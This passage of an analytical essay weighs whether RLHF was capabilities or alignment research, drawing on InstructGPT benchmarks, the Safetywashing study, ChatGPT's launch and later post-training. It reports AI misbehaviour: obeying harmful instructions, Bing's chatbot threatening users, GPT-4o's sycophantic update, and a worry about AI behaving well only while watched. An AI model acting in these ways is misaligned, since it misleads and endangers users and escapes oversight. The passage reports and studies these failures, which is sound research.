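Preference rates reflect ability, manners and style together, so more specific tests are more useful for classifying RLHF. The table gives some of Ouyang and colleagues' results for the 175-billion-parameter models. "With examples" means the prompt included a few solved cases. The last column shows InstructGPT itself, which was trained with both RLHF and continued practice at predicting ordinary text. Higher is better in every row except the last.

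| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised | RLHF alone | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA: true and informative answers (%) | 25.1 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |
| SQuADv2: reading comprehension, with examples | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP: reading and arithmetic, with examples | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| DROP, without examples | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English translation, with examples | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
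| Toxicity when told to be offensive (0 to 1) | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Supervised fine-tuning hardly changed GPT-3's share of answers that were both true and informative, while RLHF nearly tripled it. The supervised model made fewer false statements than GPT-3, but largely because it said less. RLHF probably didn't teach the model that many new facts, because the training used customers' requests rather than these questions. More likely, GPT-3 already had much of the information and repeated popular errors because they appear in internet text. The gain also depends on the wording of the prompt. When the researchers gave the models example questions and answers and told them to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, InstructGPT scored only 31.5% against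 GPT-3's 24.2%.

InstructGPT also made things up less often than GPT-3. In tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only information from the input, contractors found invented information in 21% of InstructGPT's outputs, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. Almost anyone would call this change alignment, and it also makes the product much easier to sell.

The results on toxicity and bias are less favorable. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction it was about as toxic as GPT-3, and when told to be offensive it was considerably more toxic. It did no better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias. We would expect this pattern if RLHF had mostly made the model more obedient. During training, the contractors put helpfulness first even when the request was harmful, and Ouyang and colleagues wrote that following harmful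 instructions was perhaps their models' greatest limitation.

The rest of the table shows the alignment tax. RLHF alone lowered the model's scores by 18 points in reading comprehension and 13 in translation. On the smallest model, even a penalty a hundred times the usual one for drifting from the starting point didn't reverse the losses, and it greatly lowered the scores the reward model gave the answers. The researchers got better results by mixing ordinary text into the training, with eight passages for every answer the model practised on. This removed most of the losses without making contractors like the answers less.

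The exception is DROP without examples in the prompt, where the score fell by almost half and did not recover. Most of that fall happened in the supervised stage, before any reinforcement learning. InstructGPT's score more than doubled, from 15.2 to 33.3, when the prompt contained examples, so the model evidently still had the ability but had stopped giving the kind of answer that scores well on the test. Tuning had made this ability harder to elicit, although it made some of GPT-3's other abilities easier to elicit.

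### Ability, or access to it?

The "alignment bonuses" that Anthropic reported in larger models also seem to come mostly from better access to abilities the models already had. Bai and colleagues averaged scores on seven standard tests of knowledge and language. After RLHF, their models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters scored higher when the prompt contained no examples and about the same when it contained some. This suggests that RLHF and a good prompt helped in much the same way.

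The feedback data may have contributed to the losses in small models. People had given their feedback on conversations with the 52-billion-parameter models, so the small models were learning from comparisons between answers unlike their own. The losses still matter for the history, because anyone who had tested RLHF only on small models would have concluded that it traded capability for good behaviour, and would have had little reason to worry about a capabilities externality.

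Bai and colleagues also tested whether the training affects unrelated skills. They took models already tuned on Python code and gave them the usual conversational RLHF, with feedback that contained almost no programming. The larger models then wrote correct programs more often. This could be seen as a modest gain in ability on a commercially important task, from a procedure meant to make models helpful and harmless. However, with a couple of code examples in its prompt, the model without RLHF did slightly better than the RLHF model. When the prompt instead included faulty code, which usually makes a model's own code worse, RLHF gave no advantage.

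How a model responded to harmful requests depended on the human comparisons used to train it. Anthropic collected separate sets of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Models trained only for helpfulness were far easier to provoke into harmful answers than those trained for both. A reward model fitted to only one of the sets did much worse than chance at predicting people's choices in the other. Whether RLHF makes a model safer or more useful therefore depends on the training data as much as on the method.

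The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) makes a similar comparison for a much stronger model, using the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams. The average score was 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after, and OpenAI concluded that the training had not substantially altered the base model's capability. Scores on individual exams moved in both directions. The score on the quantitative part of the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, rose from 57.5% to 67.5%, while the SAT mathematics score fell from 91.4% to 86.2%. These exams are short, so a few questions can produce changes of this size.

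This is the clearest evidence that RLHF added little knowledge or reasoning ability, at least in that model. However, multiple-choice questions test very little of what RLHF teaches. The model only has to pick a letter, not work out what the user wants or write an essay that answers the question. OpenAI didn't make the same comparison for written answers, because its way of collecting them probably favoured a model that follows instructions. That is reasonable for a test of underlying ability, but it leaves out the advantage that made RLHF valuable.

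One can try to put all these effects on one scale. Davidson and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed the compute-equivalent gain: how many times more training computation the original model would have needed to improve by the same amount. If a base model trained with computing $C$ matches, after tuning, an untuned model trained with $C'$, then

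$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}.$$

They estimated that most of the techniques they surveyed, including prompting methods and tool use, improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would.

The measure gives very different answers for InstructGPT depending on the test. OpenAI had trained its GPT-3 models on the same amount of text, so their training compute is roughly proportional to their size. Contractors preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which puts the gain above 130. On DROP without examples, the largest InstructGPT scored 15.2, lower than the smallest GPT-3 at 17.7, which puts the gain below 1/130. GPT-4's exam average would put it at about 1. A critic can therefore cite an enormous acceleration and a defender can cite none, both from experiments that nobody disputes. The gain above 130 is closer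 to what customers care about, but it doesn't mean that RLHF made models capable of harder things years earlier, because the small InstructGPT hadn't acquired the large model's knowledge.

### How much of this needs reinforcement learning

If RLHF mainly brings out what the base model already has, a simpler method might do the same. Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no reinforcement learning. Judges rated its answers as good as or better than those of text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65% of comparisons, and as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43%. The researchers suggested the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and ability in its original training and that tuning teaches it which style to use.

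*LIMA* is the best experimental support for the view that imitation could have replaced RLHF. But the two models it compared had different base models, so the 65% doesn't isolate the effect of the tuning. OpenAI's products allow a rough comparison within one family. The company trained text-davinci-002 by supervised methods, on human-written answers and on model answers that people had rated highly, and introduced reinforcement learning with text-davinci-003. People have compared the two to estimate the effect of reinforcement learning, but they were commercial releases and not a controlled experiment, so other changes may explain any difference. The 73% from the InstructGPT paper remains better evidence because the researchers controlled what varied.

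Lambert accepts that tuning mostly draws out a base model's potential but rejects the claim that this is superficial. He thinks people who regard RLHF as mere "vibes" make the same mistake. Developers can train a base model with reinforcement learning on some mathematics problems and get a model that writes out long chains of reasoning and scores higher on a range of reasoning tests. This shows that tuning can do more than adjust style, but it isn't an example of RLHF, because checking a mathematics answer doesn't require human judgement. Findings about this kind of reward may not carry over to rewards based on human judgement.

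Researchers who study this newer training often measure the difference between adding and eliciting ability with a statistic called pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

Suppose a base model has a probability $p$ of 5% of solving a problem on a single attempt. Its chance of solving the problem at least once in 32 attempts, called pass@32, is then about 81%. Training that raises $p$ to 50% makes the model ten times as reliable on a single attempt but raises pass@32 by less than 20 points, because the base model could already usually find the solution within 32 attempts. Researchers call this sharpening. If $p$ was practically zero before training, a rise in pass@32 means that the model now solves problems it could almost never solve in 32 attempts before.

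*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports evidence that reinforcement learning can expand what a model is able to produce. The researchers trained a model on mathematics with reinforcement learning before it had finished pre-training, without a supervised stage in between. Both pass@1 and pass@32 rose, which they took as a sign of expansion. They also found that supervised fine-tuning lowered the average on six tests outside mathematics by 4 to 8 points, while reinforcement learning left it almost unchanged. This reverses the usual account of the alignment tax, which attributes the losses to reinforcement learning, but it fits the InstructGPT result on DROP, where imitation caused most of the decline.

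In the same experiments, base models that solved the test problems more often within $k$ attempts generally did better after reinforcement learning. The line between adding an ability and eliciting it isn't sharp, since training that raises a success rate from one in a million to one in two has, for practical purposes, created an ability. Still, the evidence suggests that RLHF as developers used it up to 2023 mostly made existing abilities easier to access and changed the model's default behavior. The later kind of reinforcement learning is more plausibly capabilities research, and people who say that "RL" drives AI progress often don't distinguish it from RLHF.

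### The Safetywashing study

All of these experiments compare versions of one model. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether, across many models, the tests used to measure safety merely track general capability. If they do, a company can train a bigger model and present its higher "safety" score as progress on safety, which the researchers call safetywashing. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, led the work, so the criticism came from inside the safety field.

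They first needed a single number for general capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and common sense, and rescaled each test to have the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests along which the models differ most. If $B_{ij}$ is the rescaled score of model $i$ on test $j$, and $v_j$ is the weight of test $j$, the model's capability score is

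$$\text{score}_i = \sum_{j=1}^{12} B_{ij}\,v_j.$$

This one combination accounted for about 71% of the variation among the models. Scores ranged from −7.6 for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to 4.9 for a large Mixtral model. The conclusions don't seem to depend on the statistical method. One of the study's co-authors, replying to readers of the accompanying post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, thought a simple average of the tests would have given very similar results.

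Next they ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. With $n$ models and no ties it is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. Take five models, and suppose the safety ranking agrees with the capability ranking except that the first and second models have changed places, and so have the fourth and fifth. The squared differences add up to 4, and the correlation is $1-24/120=0.8$.

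Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.79 between capability and scores on MT-Bench, a conversation test in which a language model grades answers by criteria meant to match people's preferences. For Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between the answers of two anonymous models, the correlation was 0.62. Ren and colleagues count anything below 0.40 as low. Correlations with the amount of computing used in training were almost the same. The capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, and the mathematics sections of the two main American college entrance tests correlate at about 0.82.

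These two tests measure what RLHF optimises, which is how much people like the answers. Ren and colleagues conclude that "alignment" in this sense is very close to capability, and that a laboratory can advance it without advancing safety. They suggest "business alignment" as a name for fitting models to preferences about summaries, copy-editing and code. They also describe how work can be labelled as safety research because a safety team or a famous safety researcher produced it, even if different framing and authors would make it an ordinary capabilities paper. They don't name RLHF in that passage, but several critics have described its history this way.

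Other safety tests gave different results. TruthfulQA, on which InstructGPT had done well, had a correlation of 0.81 with capability, and a test of moral knowledge had one of 0.82. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, had weak to moderate negative correlations with capability, from −0.28 to −0.43. Sycophancy, the tendency to give the answer the user seems to want, got worse as models became more capable, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the safety score. Around half of the safety tests in the study correlated highly with capability. The rest included tests for failures that matter for RLHF's claim to be alignment research, such as sycophancy, which human raters may well reward.

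### What a correlation across models cannot show

The study compares finished models and doesn't measure what any training method did to them, so its correlation of 0.79 doesn't show how much of RLHF is capabilities research. If RLHF raised the preference score of each of the five models by 20 points, their ranking and the correlation would be the same as if it had contributed nothing. Measuring RLHF's contribution requires holding the base model fixed, as Ouyang and colleagues did.

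Ren and colleagues make a related point about calibration, meaning how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. One common measure, the Brier score, correlates with accuracy at 0.96 across language models, so it is a poor guide to which model is better calibrated. It may still be good for comparing calibration techniques on a single model. They doubt that people would keep to single-model comparisons in practice, because a popular score creates strong pressure to raise it by any means. That is a good reason to distrust companies' announcements, but it doesn't weaken an experiment that did hold the model constant.

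A reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* objected that more capable models tend to be newer, and newer models may also have had more safety work done on them. A safety score could then rise with capability even though the safety work caused the rise. Anyone could also lower a test's correlation with capability by including more models that had received special safety training. A co-author agreed that the correlations don't show causation, depend on the choice of models and tests, and might not hold for future systems. The co-author thought the method makes most sense among models trained with the same mix of techniques. They had expected RLHF to tie truthfulness and low toxicity more closely to capability, but the differences they saw between base and chat models were smaller and less consistent than expected.

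The co-author then made a remark that complicates using the study against RLHF. They wrote that researchers would ideally find training methods that tie *all* safety properties to capability, so that every stronger model would also be safer. By that standard, a high correlation after RLHF could be a sign of success. On MT-Bench the correlation was 0.64 among base models and 0.79 among chat models, as one would expect if tuning had made capable models use their ability to help the user more reliably. The same figure also fits the critic's view that preference tests measure little besides ability. The study's advice is that people whose aim is safety should work on something else if a problem shrinks as models grow, which is easier to defend than either reading. But this advice is about future work, and it doesn't follow that work on the problem was capabilities research when people began it.

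### Later tests of the method

Studies from 2025 and 2026 support the suspicion of safety tests but make it harder to separate safety neatly from capability. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 tests, 39 of them for safety. Tests that measure the same thing should rank models in a similar order, and tests of different things should agree less. Safety tests meant to measure the same property often agreed only weakly. Tests of different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed with each other as well as tests of the same capability did. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, followed performance on reasoning tests more closely than it followed other tests of bias, which repeats a result from the earlier study almost exactly. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model.

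*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reuses Ren and colleagues' data for nine safety tests that don't track capability, and finds that, apart from three jailbreak tests, many of them barely correlate with each other either. Removing capability from "safety" therefore leaves several unrelated properties on which to score RLHF, and RLHF may help with some and hurt others. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and also found significant shortcomings, technical and otherwise.

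A smaller study shows how easily such correlations mislead. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models on safety tests for agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools. Among seven models, those better at recognising harmless behaviour seemed worse at refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

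The scoring rule mattered as much as the sample. In one of their tests, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Under the official rule, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.69, higher than five real models. The test's correlation with a standard knowledge test was 0.71 when Wang and colleagues scored it by balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, and 0.16 when they scored it by success on the safe records alone. Ren and colleagues had more models and many more tests, so their main result is more reliable than these correlations, but single figures such as the 0.62 for Chatbot Arena should be read with wide margins of error.

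Human preference, which the InstructGPT paper used as its main evidence of alignment, has since been used to measure capability. Ren and colleagues took Chatbot Arena ratings as a standard measure of alignment and found that they resembled measures of capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether agents will use dangerous abilities, uses the same ratings, under the site's newer name LMArena, as its measure of general capability. It finds almost no relation between these ratings and safety, with a correlation of about 0.10. Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the highest ratings and was among the most prone to misuse dangerous abilities, while Claude 4 Sonnet, also highly rated, was much less so.

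## ChatGPT and other deployed systems: what the record shows about RLHF's commercial role

Deployed products are better evidence than contractors' ratings of how many people will use a product and how rival companies will react to it, because the ratings measure neither. But nobody ran these products as experiments. Companies changed several things at once, chose when to release the result, and explained their reasons afterwards.

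### How OpenAI built ChatGPT

ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, a question-answering model that searched the web. John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who led the work, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in May 2024 that question answering "really wants to be in a chat", because people have follow-up questions and the model sometimes needs clarification. His group therefore made the next version conversational and built it on GPT-3.5, a base model that finished training in early 2022 and turned out to be good at helping with code. The assistant could browse the web at first, but the group focused less on browsing once they saw how much the model could answer without it. In *What just happened?*, Ngo quotes a researcher from the team who called ChatGPT "WebGPT minus the Web".

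For part of 2022, chat was a side project at OpenAI, whose main reinforcement learning effort went into the instruction-following models it was selling to developers. GPT-4 finished training that August, and Schulman recalls that its first instruction-tuned versions were so good that people forgot about chat for a while. The group later combined the conversational data with the instruction data. Schulman thinks the chat format also improved the feedback. Contractors found it hard to judge whether a model had completed a text "in a nice or helpful way", whereas most people have some idea how a helpful robot should talk. If so, the chat format contributed to RLHF itself by improving the data it used.

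OpenAI (2022) described ChatGPT's training in its launch announcement. Human trainers wrote conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. GPT-3.5 learned to imitate these conversations, along with the InstructGPT examples converted into dialogue. OpenAI then used the same ranking and reinforcement learning method as for InstructGPT, repeating it over several rounds.

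The ChatGPT announcement credits nearly 90 people, with Schulman first. Kara Manke, writing for the University of California, Berkeley, says that the reinforcement learning team under Schulman developed ChatGPT, so it was not the alignment team's product. The credits do include Jan Leike, who ran the alignment team, and Long Ouyang, the first author of the InstructGPT paper. Schulman had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, though most of his work was on reinforcement learning. Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, remembers Schulman giving reasons to regard WebGPT as an alignment project, roughly that a model able to look things up would be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined the WebGPT project, including Jacob Hilton, who is listed fourth in the ChatGPT credits.

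### What OpenAI said at launch and afterwards

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free "research preview" and discussed RLHF mainly as a safety measure, crediting it with "substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs". OpenAI also admitted that the feedback had caused some faults. For example, the model was wordy partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough.

To show how ChatGPT improved on InstructGPT, OpenAI published both models' answers to a request to describe Christopher Columbus's arrival in the US in 2015. InstructGPT wrote that Columbus was very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus had died in 1506, then played along. OpenAI said it had trained both models with the same methods, with slight differences in how it collected the data. Because both models were trained with RLHF, the comparison can't show what RLHF adds.

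ChatGPT's popularity surprised its makers. Heaven (2023) interviewed four of them for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*. Liam Fedus, a scientist on the project, said they hadn't wanted to "oversell it as a big fundamental advance", and that the conversational data had turned out to help a lot. Schulman said ChatGPT scored about the same as its predecessors on standard benchmarks but was more accessible and usable. Leike agreed that it wasn't fundamentally more capable, and said "we made it more aligned with what humans want to do with it". He called this amazing progress, but said the team didn't understand why ChatGPT had gone viral.

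Leike was using OpenAI's broad definition of alignment, under which ChatGPT's popularity was a success for alignment research. A critic can accept everything he said about the product and still conclude that the definition is too broad.

RLHF also made the release easier to justify. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that the model had learned to refuse many requests simply from training on human preferences. Schulman said the team had been willing to release ChatGPT as long as it was better than existing models on factuality and other safety issues, and their limited tests suggested that it was. A method that makes a model behave better can therefore lead to an earlier release, even if it adds nothing to the model's abilities.

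Soon after ChatGPT's launch, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, described a commercial problem for chatbot makers. Whenever a company released a chatbot, journalists tried to make it say something racist, and when they succeeded, the company either withdrew it or promised to do better. RLHF was OpenAI's main defence. Alexander doubted that it could prevent every failure, citing an experiment at Redwood Research, a safety organisation, in which halving a model's failure rate took about 6,000 examples of errors. If each further 6,000 halved the rate again, 60,000 examples would reduce it to about a thousandth, which would still leave many failures in a product with millions of users. He expected OpenAI to solve its public relations problem anyway, but worried that the same approach would fail with an AI clever enough to behave well only while people were watching.

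### Growth and the response of other companies

ChatGPT reached a million users in as little as five days (Bove, 2023). The investment bank UBS estimated that it had 57 million users by the end of December (ITIF, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok’s or Instagram’s*, 2023). UBS's estimate for January was 100 million monthly users, which made ChatGPT the fastest-growing consumer application in history, according to Hu (*ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, 2023). TikTok took about nine months to reach 100 million users, and Instagram took two and a half years.

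The January estimate of 100 million users relied on traffic data from an outside firm, Similarweb. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) put more trust in a figure of more than 30 million users after two months, which two people with inside knowledge had given a newspaper. That would still be remarkable growth, but the January estimate could be about three times too high.

Google declared an internal "code red", and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, warned that ChatGPT could threaten the future of search. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) reports Pichai's later account that Google would probably have launched its own chatbot "maybe a few months down the line", but hadn't yet got it to a level that people would have accepted from Google. His account suggests that ChatGPT brought public chatbots forward only slightly, but also that Google was held up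 more by its chatbot's faults than by a lack of ability. RLHF is a method for reducing such faults. Google also had a much larger reputation to protect than OpenAI did.

On 23 January 2023, OpenAI (2023) announced a "multi-year, multi-billion dollar investment" from Microsoft, which had already invested in 2019 and 2021. Microsoft wouldn't disclose the amount, but Bloomberg's source put it at $10 billion over several years, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft’s new multibillion-dollar OpenAI investment comes with new level of secrecy*. The whole sum can't be attributed to ChatGPT, because Microsoft was interested in OpenAI's models before ChatGPT was released. According to an account by Jordi Ribas, a Microsoft executive responsible for search, summarised in Windows Central's *Microsoft shares the secret sauce behind its Prometheus model*, OpenAI showed Microsoft a model considerably stronger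 than GPT-3.5 in the summer of 2022, and Microsoft then began looking for ways to put it into its search engine, Bing. ChatGPT may still have made the investment larger or quicker.

### Why the launch cannot isolate RLHF

At least four things distinguished ChatGPT from the GPT-3 that OpenAI had offered developers since 2020: RLHF, a chat format with matching data, free access for anyone, and a better base model. Leike told Heaven that the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year before ChatGPT. They had caused no comparable excitement, so the format and access might explain most of the excitement about ChatGPT.

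The quiet reception of the earlier GPT-3.5 models doesn't show that RLHF was unimportant, because text-davinci-002 had only supervised tuning. OpenAI released text-davinci-003, the RLHF version, in the same week as ChatGPT, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*. Developers had been using GPT-3.5 for months by then, but they had had this RLHF version only for days.

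Patel asked Schulman whether an outsider could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Schulman thought someone could have come "decently close" with GPT-3.5, though a single round of training on human-written answers probably wouldn't have been enough. Doing it without reinforcement learning would have taken several rounds of having people edit the model's own answers and then training it on the corrected versions, which he said "looks a bit more like RL". He also thought that text-davinci-003 with a chat interface would have been fairly close, but worse at identifying the limits of its knowledge.

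Even perfect information about each ingredient might not determine RLHF's share of the credit. Suppose a chatbot with all four ingredients attracts 100 million users, but would attract only 10 million if any one were missing. Removing RLHF would then lose 90 million users, but so would removing free access or either of the other two. These losses add up to 360 million, more than the total number of users, so they can't be treated as shares of the credit. RLHF could therefore have been necessary for the ChatGPT boom without being any more responsible for it than free access was.

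Other systems from the same period had some of these ingredients and lacked others:

| System | Base model | Tuning | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002, 2022 | GPT-3.5 | Supervised | Developers |
| text-davinci-003, November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | RLHF | Developers |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | RLHF, with conversational data | Anyone, free |
| Bing chatbot, February 2023 | Early GPT-4 | Disputed | The public, at first through a waiting list |
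| Sparrow, September 2022 | DeepMind's own | RLHF | No public release |
| First Claude, 2022 | Anthropic's own | RLHF | No public release until March 2023 |

No two chatbots in the table differ only in whether they were trained with RLHF. The two developer models come closest, but neither was a mass-market product.

### Microsoft's Bing chatbot

Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot, internally named Sydney, in February 2023. Within days people were publishing conversations in which it threatened users, insisted that the year was 2022 and told a journalist that it loved him. An alignment researcher called the examples "definitely worse than the ChatGPT jailbreaks I saw" in a post that month, *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*.

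Ngo writes that Bing "wasn't trained with RLHF", and takes its behaviour as a sign that RLHF was important in making ChatGPT user-friendly. If Bing did lack RLHF, it is the nearest thing to a public test of a powerful chatbot without it. But the claim that Bing lacked RLHF is an inference by outsiders. Microsoft had little time between ChatGPT's success and Bing's launch, and reinforcement learning is much harder to set up than supervised fine-tuning. When Microsoft's head of responsible AI engineering described the safety work on Bing, she mentioned fine-tuning, simulated conversations and automatic classification of harmful ones, but not RLHF. Bing also tended to repeat itself and get stranger as a conversation went on, as models without reinforcement learning often do.

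On 1 March 2023 a Microsoft manager explained that Bing's new chat modes used "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models". This is consistent with Microsoft adding RLHF after the trouble in February, but the manager didn't say when the company started using it. In December 2023 *The New Yorker*, relying largely on people at Microsoft, reported that hundreds of workers had compared pairs of answers to train the company's version of GPT-4. The magazine placed this work before the release, which is harder to reconcile with Ngo's claim that the February version had little or no RLHF, though it may have confused the order of events. On balance the claim is plausible, but Ngo states it with more confidence than the evidence allows.

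The first tuned versions of GPT-4 inside OpenAI used everything the company had developed for its instruction-following models, including reinforcement learning. Schulman recalls in his interview that they were sometimes amazing but also made things up and gave "pretty unhinged outputs". Bing's behaviour therefore doesn't prove that RLHF was missing. Even if it was missing, that might not explain the behaviour, because Bing differed from ChatGPT in other ways. It had a stronger base model, and the February post suggested that failures of this kind might be harder to remove from larger models. It also read live search results, which soon included articles about its own outbursts. Some researchers pointed out that text-davinci-002, which had only supervised tuning, didn't repeat itself as Bing did, so Microsoft may have done the supervised tuning badly.

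Bing's chatbot is fairly good evidence that a strong base model and a chat window aren't enough to make a dependable product, but weak evidence that only RLHF could have made it dependable. Microsoft limited the length of conversations and kept the service running while it changed the models.

### Sparrow and the first Claude

DeepMind had an RLHF chatbot, Sparrow, two months before ChatGPT. At ChatGPT's launch, The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* mentioned Sparrow as a recent system also trained with human feedback that could look up current information. Geoffrey Irving, who had proposed debate as an alignment method while at OpenAI, led Sparrow's development. He had also started DeepMind's first large language model, Gopher, with Jack Rae in 2020. DeepMind's paper on Sparrow presented it as work on "improving alignment", and Ngo considers it important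 for the later development of Gemini, Google's main family of models.

Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, later said that he had expected the method to fail because it "seemed too easy". He also said, "The raw networks were not that compelling to talk to", and "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." These remarks are second-hand, reported by Ngo, but they are valuable because Hassabis had been sceptical about language models and had no obvious reason to flatter OpenAI's method. However, he was comparing RLHF with raw networks, which almost everyone agrees make poor chatbots. He did not address whether careful imitation would have worked about as well, which is what Christiano and others dispute.

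Anthropic also had a chatbot before ChatGPT. The company said in March 2023 that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research rather than release it. Ngo, who criticizes Anthropic in most other respects, praises the decision not to release Claude before ChatGPT. The decision shows that a company could develop RLHF without using it to start a commercial race. But Anthropic held Claude back for less than a year. It released Claude in March 2023, when other companies already had chatbots on the market and waiting longer would have done less to slow anyone down.

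By the autumn of 2022 three companies had assistants trained with RLHF, but only the one OpenAI released to the public set off a boom, which is evidence that RLHF alone was not enough to cause one. It is also harder to dismiss the role of safety researchers by saying that someone else would have built the same thing, because, as Ngo points out, that someone was often another alignment researcher who could have made the same argument about OpenAI. Irving led Sparrow, Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI to start a company whose stated purpose was safety, and several people with alignment motives worked on WebGPT and ChatGPT. Google's earlier chatbots are a partial exception. Schulman mentions Meena and LaMDA as signs that many people were already thinking about chat, though he found them better suited to playing characters than to helping with tasks like rewriting code.

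### From ChatGPT to 2026

After ChatGPT, training on preferences became a standard stage in making a language model, usually as part of what developers call post-training, which covers everything after the base model is trained. Patel told Schulman in 2024 that the then-current GPT-4 had an Elo rating about 100 points above the version OpenAI first released. Under the usual Elo formula, that means people would prefer the newer version about 64% of the time. Schulman said most of the gain came from post-training, through better and more plentiful data, different kinds of human annotation and repeated rounds of deployment, which together made a "pretty good effective compute increase". He was describing post-training as a substitute for a larger training run, which is how people normally describe capabilities research, though his list covers much more than RLHF.

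The original recipe also changed. Lambert and Timbers, in slides for a course on RLHF, describe the training stages that several developers have published. For Llama 3, in 2024, Meta trained a reward model and used it only to select the best of several answers to each prompt. It then fine-tuned the language model on those answers and applied Direct Preference Optimization, which learns from comparisons without reinforcement learning. Meta repeated this process for six rounds. Tülu 3, in November 2024, also used supervised fine-tuning and Direct Preference Optimization. Anthropic had meanwhile begun replacing some human judgements with an AI model's. Learning from preferences became standard, but many of the systems that people loosely describe as trained with RLHF have dropped the reinforcement learning, the human judges or both.

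The best-known failure of such training was OpenAI's update of 25 April 2025 to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users quickly noticed that the new version flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company said that it had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It thought that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

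For example, suppose the main reward model scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while users' ratings favour the flattering answer by 0.6. With equal weights, the honest answer wins by 0.4. If the developers double the weight on users' ratings and both sets of scores stay the same, the flattering answer wins by 0.2.

OpenAI's usual tests had not caught the sycophancy, and none of the tests it required before a release checked for it. Users who tried the update early seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the other results were good. Wentworth had argued in 2022 that training on approval favours whatever pleases the people giving it, and here it did so in a product with hundreds of millions of users. But the public noticed within days and the company reversed the change, which is the kind of visible,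 correctable failure Christiano had hoped deployed systems would produce. A subtler form of flattery might have lasted much longer. The episode also complicates the idea that RLHF simply serves commercial interests, because users' immediate approval was a poor guide to what the company wanted to sell.

Since late 2024, developers have put more effort into rewarding models for results that a program can check, such as a correct mathematics answer. Tülu 3's last training stage used this method, which its developers named "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". The approach became famous through OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, which were trained to reason at length before answering. Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in November 2025, updated the Tülu 3 recipe for reasoning.

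This later work used RLHF's algorithms, and probably some of its staff and software, but not the human feedback. In 2026, much of an assistant's ability to fix a large program comes from its base model and from training on tasks whose results are checked automatically. Training on preferences has more effect on how the assistant explains the fix, whether it reports that a test is still failing, and whether it tells the user that the original plan was bad.

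## What the inventors say about their own work

The people who built RLHF know why they began and what they expected, which can't be learned from products or benchmarks. They also have reputations to protect, and they made most of their public comments after ChatGPT, when they knew what critics were accusing them of. Christiano is the only one known for a point-by-point defence of the research. Irving, Leike, Schulman and Amodei have mostly explained themselves in interviews or in passing.

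### Christiano's history of the project

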